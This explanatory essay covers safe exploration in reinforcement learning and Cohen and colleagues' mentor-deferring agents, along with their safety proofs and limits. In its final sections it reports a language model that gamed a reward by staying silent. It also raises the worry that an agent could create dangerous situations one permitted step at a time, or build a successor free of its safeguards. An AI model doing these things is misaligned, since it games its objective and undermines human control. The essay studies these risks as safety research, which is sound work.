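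Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. The theorem partly justifies this assumption by showing how poor an agent's prospects are without it. But Cohen and colleagues argue that the assumption hides the failures that matter. Wrongly assuming a neat distribution of noise often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse in reality, but wrongly assuming that any mistake can be undone may cause it to fail catastrophically.

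Recoverability can be a strong assumption, even when made for mathematical convenience. Leike defines an environment as recoverable if, as time passes, an agent loses less and less by having behaved badly until then. He proves that in such environments, an agent whose expected gap goes to 0 also has average regret that goes to 0. Average regret is the reward per step that the agent misses by not having followed the best policy from the start. This theorem would apply to Inq.

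But suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent five steps away from a place where it earns 1 forever. With γ = 0.9, the agent then loses 0.41 of value at any age, so this environment is not recoverable, even though it has no traps. If the horizon grew, those five steps would matter less and less. Recoverability is therefore much easier to satisfy with the growing horizons that Inq's proof excludes.

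*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) still treats the need to try every finite sequence of actions as a fundamental problem for agents in general environments. The most direct objection is that nobody needs an agent that does well in *every* computable environment. A reader made this objection under Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The reader wrote that the theorem concerns agents that must allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, but that in real life the laws won't change, so a person can get optimal results without exploring so exhaustively.

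Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true environment exists and that one could follow it. But he countered that people are only "pretty sure" the laws won't change. He argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us to choose between destroying ourselves and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies too.

The objection is logically correct. The proof depends on an imagined world in which one more try brings endless reward, so it would not apply to an agent that could rule out all such worlds. But it is hard to know which ones to rule out. In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. That possibility is easy to rule out, but it is much harder to say in advance whether an untested drug is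 a cure or a poison. An agent that refuses to find out may miss a cure.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought that some exploration could still be safe, because an agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but he is fairly sure they won't kill him. This seems sensible, but it does not make an agent asymptotically optimal, since the agent would leave some possibilities untested forever. The agent also needs a source for its confidence, and in the case of food, much of that confidence comes from other people having eaten the food first.

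Another reader asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI, which may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that the balance is right. He thought that "exploration isn't safe", and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity.

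## Letting a mentor explore: Cohen's safer agents

Cohen and his co-authors have designed several agents that leave exploration to a mentor. The mentor is a trusted person or policy that chooses the action whenever the agent defers. The agents differ mainly in how they decide when to defer.

The earliest of these agents is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed to have no reason to seek power outside a sealed room. BoMAI acts in a series of episodes and tries to maximise reward only in the current one. It hands a whole episode to a human mentor with probability min{1, η × expected information gain}. Like Inq, it explores more when there is more to learn, but it doesn't need Inq's overlapping expeditions of every length because it disregards everything after the current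 episode. BoMAI's exploration probability goes to 0, and its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that asking for help side-steps the problem of safe exploration, and that expected information gain determines when to ask.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee in the same 2020 paper that proved that agents like Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated. Unlike BoMAI, Mentee cares about rewards beyond the current episode, so its rule for exploring is almost the same as Inq's. For every length m, it works out how much it would expect to learn if the mentor acted for the next m steps. It keeps the results from recent steps, as Inq keeps its old expeditions. Each of these stretches contributes

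ρ = 1/(m²(m+1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected gain}

to the exploration probability β, which is now the probability that Mentee defers. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest value under the mixture ξ, just as Inq does.

The important change is that Mentee measures the information gain only from doing whatever the mentor would do, whereas Inq searches all possible plans for the most informative one, however dangerous it is. Mentee is not given the mentor's policy, so it assigns probabilities to many possible policies and updates them only when it sees the mentor act. Its information gain therefore includes what it learns about the mentor as well as about the environment.

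Inq's proof applies to Mentee with few changes, with m steps of the mentor's policy replacing an m-step expedition. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn about the mentor and the environment together, so with probability 1 every ρ goes to 0, β does too, and Mentee relies on the mentor less and less.

The next step gives a weaker result for Mentee than for Inq. When Inq has little to learn from its best expedition, it must be predicting the results of every plan well. For Mentee, the same step shows only that it predicts the results of the mentor's policy well. Like any Bayesian agent, Mentee also comes to predict the results of its own policy. Suppose its estimates of both policies' values are within 0.01 of the truth. It chose its own policy because that policy's estimated value was at least as high as the mentor's, so its true value can be at most 0.02 below the mentor's. Any shortfall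 shrinks as the estimates improve, so with a bounded horizon, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, with probability 1.

An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it could never do better and would take up the mentor's time forever. Mentee can do better, so the mentor has to be safe at the task but doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing program that people trust but would like to improve on.

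Like Inq's guarantee, Mentee's still holds if the agent has already ruined itself.

### A test with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10×10 grids in which each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 per step forever. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and again gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. One step in a trap cancels out the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser, and an agent that enters ten unknown cells has an 89% chance of finding at least one trap.

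Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The published results use a single random seed, though several others gave similar results. Mentee deferred on about one step in 15 (a fraction of 0.067 ± 0.025). The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee could let the mentor lead it safely to a dispenser and then exploit the dispenser, which the mentor did not do because it moved at random. Mentee still lost some reward because its deferral probability fell slowly and the mentor kept leading it away from the dispenser.

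The set-up favoured Mentee in two ways. All the agents began by giving every unknown cell a 1 in 4 chance of containing a trap, so Mentee had good reason to avoid them even when it wasn't deferring. Mentee also assumed that the mentor chose at random among some set of directions in each cell, which is roughly what this mentor did. Outside a test, an agent may not know what the dangers look like or how its mentor chooses.

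### When the agent exploits

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its exploitation has no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting. For example, if the mentor always drives around a frozen lake, Mentee never sees anyone drive on the ice. If it thinks the ice will probably hold, it may drive straight across because that looks like the best route.

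In a simple environment, the agent could avoid this by taking only actions it had seen the mentor take in the same state. In general environments, the same state may never recur, and even if it did, an action that was safe before might not be safe now. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead make the agent plan for the worst case. The agent ranks the candidate environments by their current weights and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share p of the total weight. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

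Suppose that in the lake example, one environment has weight 0.90, and in it the ice holds and crossing has a value of 0.9. A second has weight 0.08, and in it the ice breaks and crossing has a value of 0. Other environments share the remaining 0.02, and the road has a value of 0.5 in every environment. Crossing has an expected value of at least 0.81, so Mentee would cross. A pessimistic agent with p = 0.95 considers both of the main environments, and since the worst case for crossing is 0, it takes the road. With p = 0.85, it would consider only the first environment and cross.

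An agent this cautious would hardly explore on its own, so it too has a mentor. It uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide when to defer. At each step, it randomly draws an environment and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs, then calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the sampled value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, it defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0, which means that no plan is sure to earn any reward.

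The pessimistic agent therefore asks for help when the mentor might earn much more reward, whereas Inq explores when there is much to learn. The pessimistic agent keeps Inq's Bayesian beliefs and random exploration that dies out by itself. It drops information gain, so it no longer needs a prior with finite entropy.

Cohen and Hutter prove the same two results as for Mentee: the probability of deferring goes to 0, and the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Pessimism doesn't prevent this because the leading environments' predictions of what happens under the agent's own policy converge, so the worst case among them approaches the truth. If the mentor could do better, the agent would keep deferring until it had learned enough about the mentor's policy to match it.

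### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem bounds the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, is ever the first to cause a given event. An event can be anything that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action within certain limits on time and memory.

For any such event, the agent's candidates include a copy of the true environment μ that behaves exactly like μ until the event happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until then, the two make the same predictions, so the copy's weight stays at a constant fraction c of μ's weight. The environments that the agent ignores have a total weight below 1 − p, so it can't ignore the copy if the copy's weight is greater than that. While the agent considers the copy, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will pick an action with a better worst case, or defer to the mentor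 if there isn't one.

This reverses the argument of the Try Everything lemma, with an imagined loss of all reward in place of an imagined endless reward.

The protection can fail only if the weight on μ falls to (1 − p)/c. The probability that the weight ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction, as in the first step of Inq's proof. Therefore

probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − p)/(c × w(μ)).

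If c and w(μ) are both 0.01, keeping this probability to 1% requires p = 0.999999. The 1% limit applies to all events with c of at least 0.01 taken together, since the protection fails for any of them only if the weight on μ falls too far. The designers don't have to list these events or know how to describe them.

Those values of c and w(μ) are optimistic. Describing the real world might take many bits, which would make w(μ) tiny. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent gathers evidence for μ. If this raised the weight on μ to 0.5, p = 0.99995 would be enough. But this wouldn't raise c, and the agent still couldn't distinguish μ from environments that differ only in how they respond to actions the mentor never takes.

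It is less clear how much such a cautious agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a high p would make the two indistinguishable, and found a simple case in which it doesn't. The mentor tosses a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. At any p, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run. For harder tasks, they argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with p = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. This is plausible, but an agent with p = 0.999999 can rely only on patterns that are about 99.9999% certain, so the settings that make the agent safe also weaken the case that it would be much more capable than a person.

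### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen achieve a similar caution without planning for the worst case. Their Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but it believes that rewards can be as low as −L, where L is large, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The agent learns from experience that familiar behaviour doesn't lead to −L, but it has no such evidence about anything new. If it assigns probability q to a new action bringing −L forever, it values that action at no more than 1 − (L+1)q. With L = 1,000, a probability of 0.2% lowers this bound to about −1. Ebtekar and Cohen intend this to prevent the agent from harming itself and from obtaining reward in harmful ways its designers never foresaw.

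The agent defers for one step whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. It also explores on a fixed schedule. At step t it starts following a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), and continues for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a 1% chance of starting a 23-step stretch at step 1,000,000, so the mentors still choose almost a fifth of the actions. By step 1,000,000,000 they choose about 3%.

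Golden Handcuffs keeps little of Inq's exploration rule, since it explores on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent expects to learn. This is enough because its target is more lenient than Inq's. Over T steps, the expected number of steps on which the agent's value falls short of its best mentor's by more than a fixed amount grows no faster than about T^(2/3). These shortfalls may continue forever, much as in weak asymptotic optimality. Mentee and the pessimistic agent have the stronger guarantee that any shortfall goes to 0, but no bound on how quickly.

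The safety result is stronger than the pessimistic agent's. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a constant, the agent is never the first to cause that event. This holds with certainty, however complex the environment is. But each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, and a large L makes the performance guarantee very slow to take effect. Even L = 1,000 only covers events for which K + C is less than ten bits. With that L, γ = 0.9, a single mentor and a starting weight of 0.01 on μ, the performance bound rules nothing out until about 10²² steps have passed, though the agent may do well much sooner.

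Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent can't be the first to achieve it. More adventurous mentors might help, if someone could verify that they were safe.

### Can the mentor stay safe?

All four designs rely on a safe mentor, but the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in the agent's plans. This is an advantage over having a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions, because someone might never stumble into a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions and still fail to recognise it when an agent begins it.

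However, the mentor has to be safe in situations that the agent has created, and the coin-tossing example shows why this is harder. Suppose an observer is watching for a slight bias towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99% certain of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but eventually does so with probability 1 when the pessimistic agent makes most of them. If p is high enough, the precedent theorem makes it unlikely that the agent makes the choice that produces this certainty. The event that the theorem was supposed to prevent still happens, usually when the mentor makes an ordinary toss of a fair coin.

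This event is harmless, but an agent could create a dangerous situation in the same way, one permitted step at a time. It could then hand control to a mentor who has never faced anything like it. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can remain safe when they inherit the results of others' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

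### Is the truth among the candidates?

The guarantees also require the agent to give some weight to the true environment from the start. BoMAI, Mentee and the pessimistic agent must also give some weight to the mentor's true policy. Golden Handcuffs doesn't need to, because it never predicts its mentors. An agent that considers every computable environment will almost certainly include the true one, but no computer could run it. A smaller set of candidates makes the agent practical but may leave out the true one. For the pessimistic agent, it may also leave out the doomed copies, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the events those copies are meant to prevent.

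*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty in language models. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for departing too far from a base model that imitates people. The paper proves that this penalty can fail if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. In a new situation, such an imitator still assigns some probability to simple behaviour that no person would choose, so a reward-seeking model can adopt that behaviour with little penalty. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing in most of its turns, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably earned a reward of 0.5.

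They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading candidates gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues could not test this, because nobody knew how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computation. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the leading candidates, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every possibility that matters. In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still listed computable approximations of their own agent as future work.
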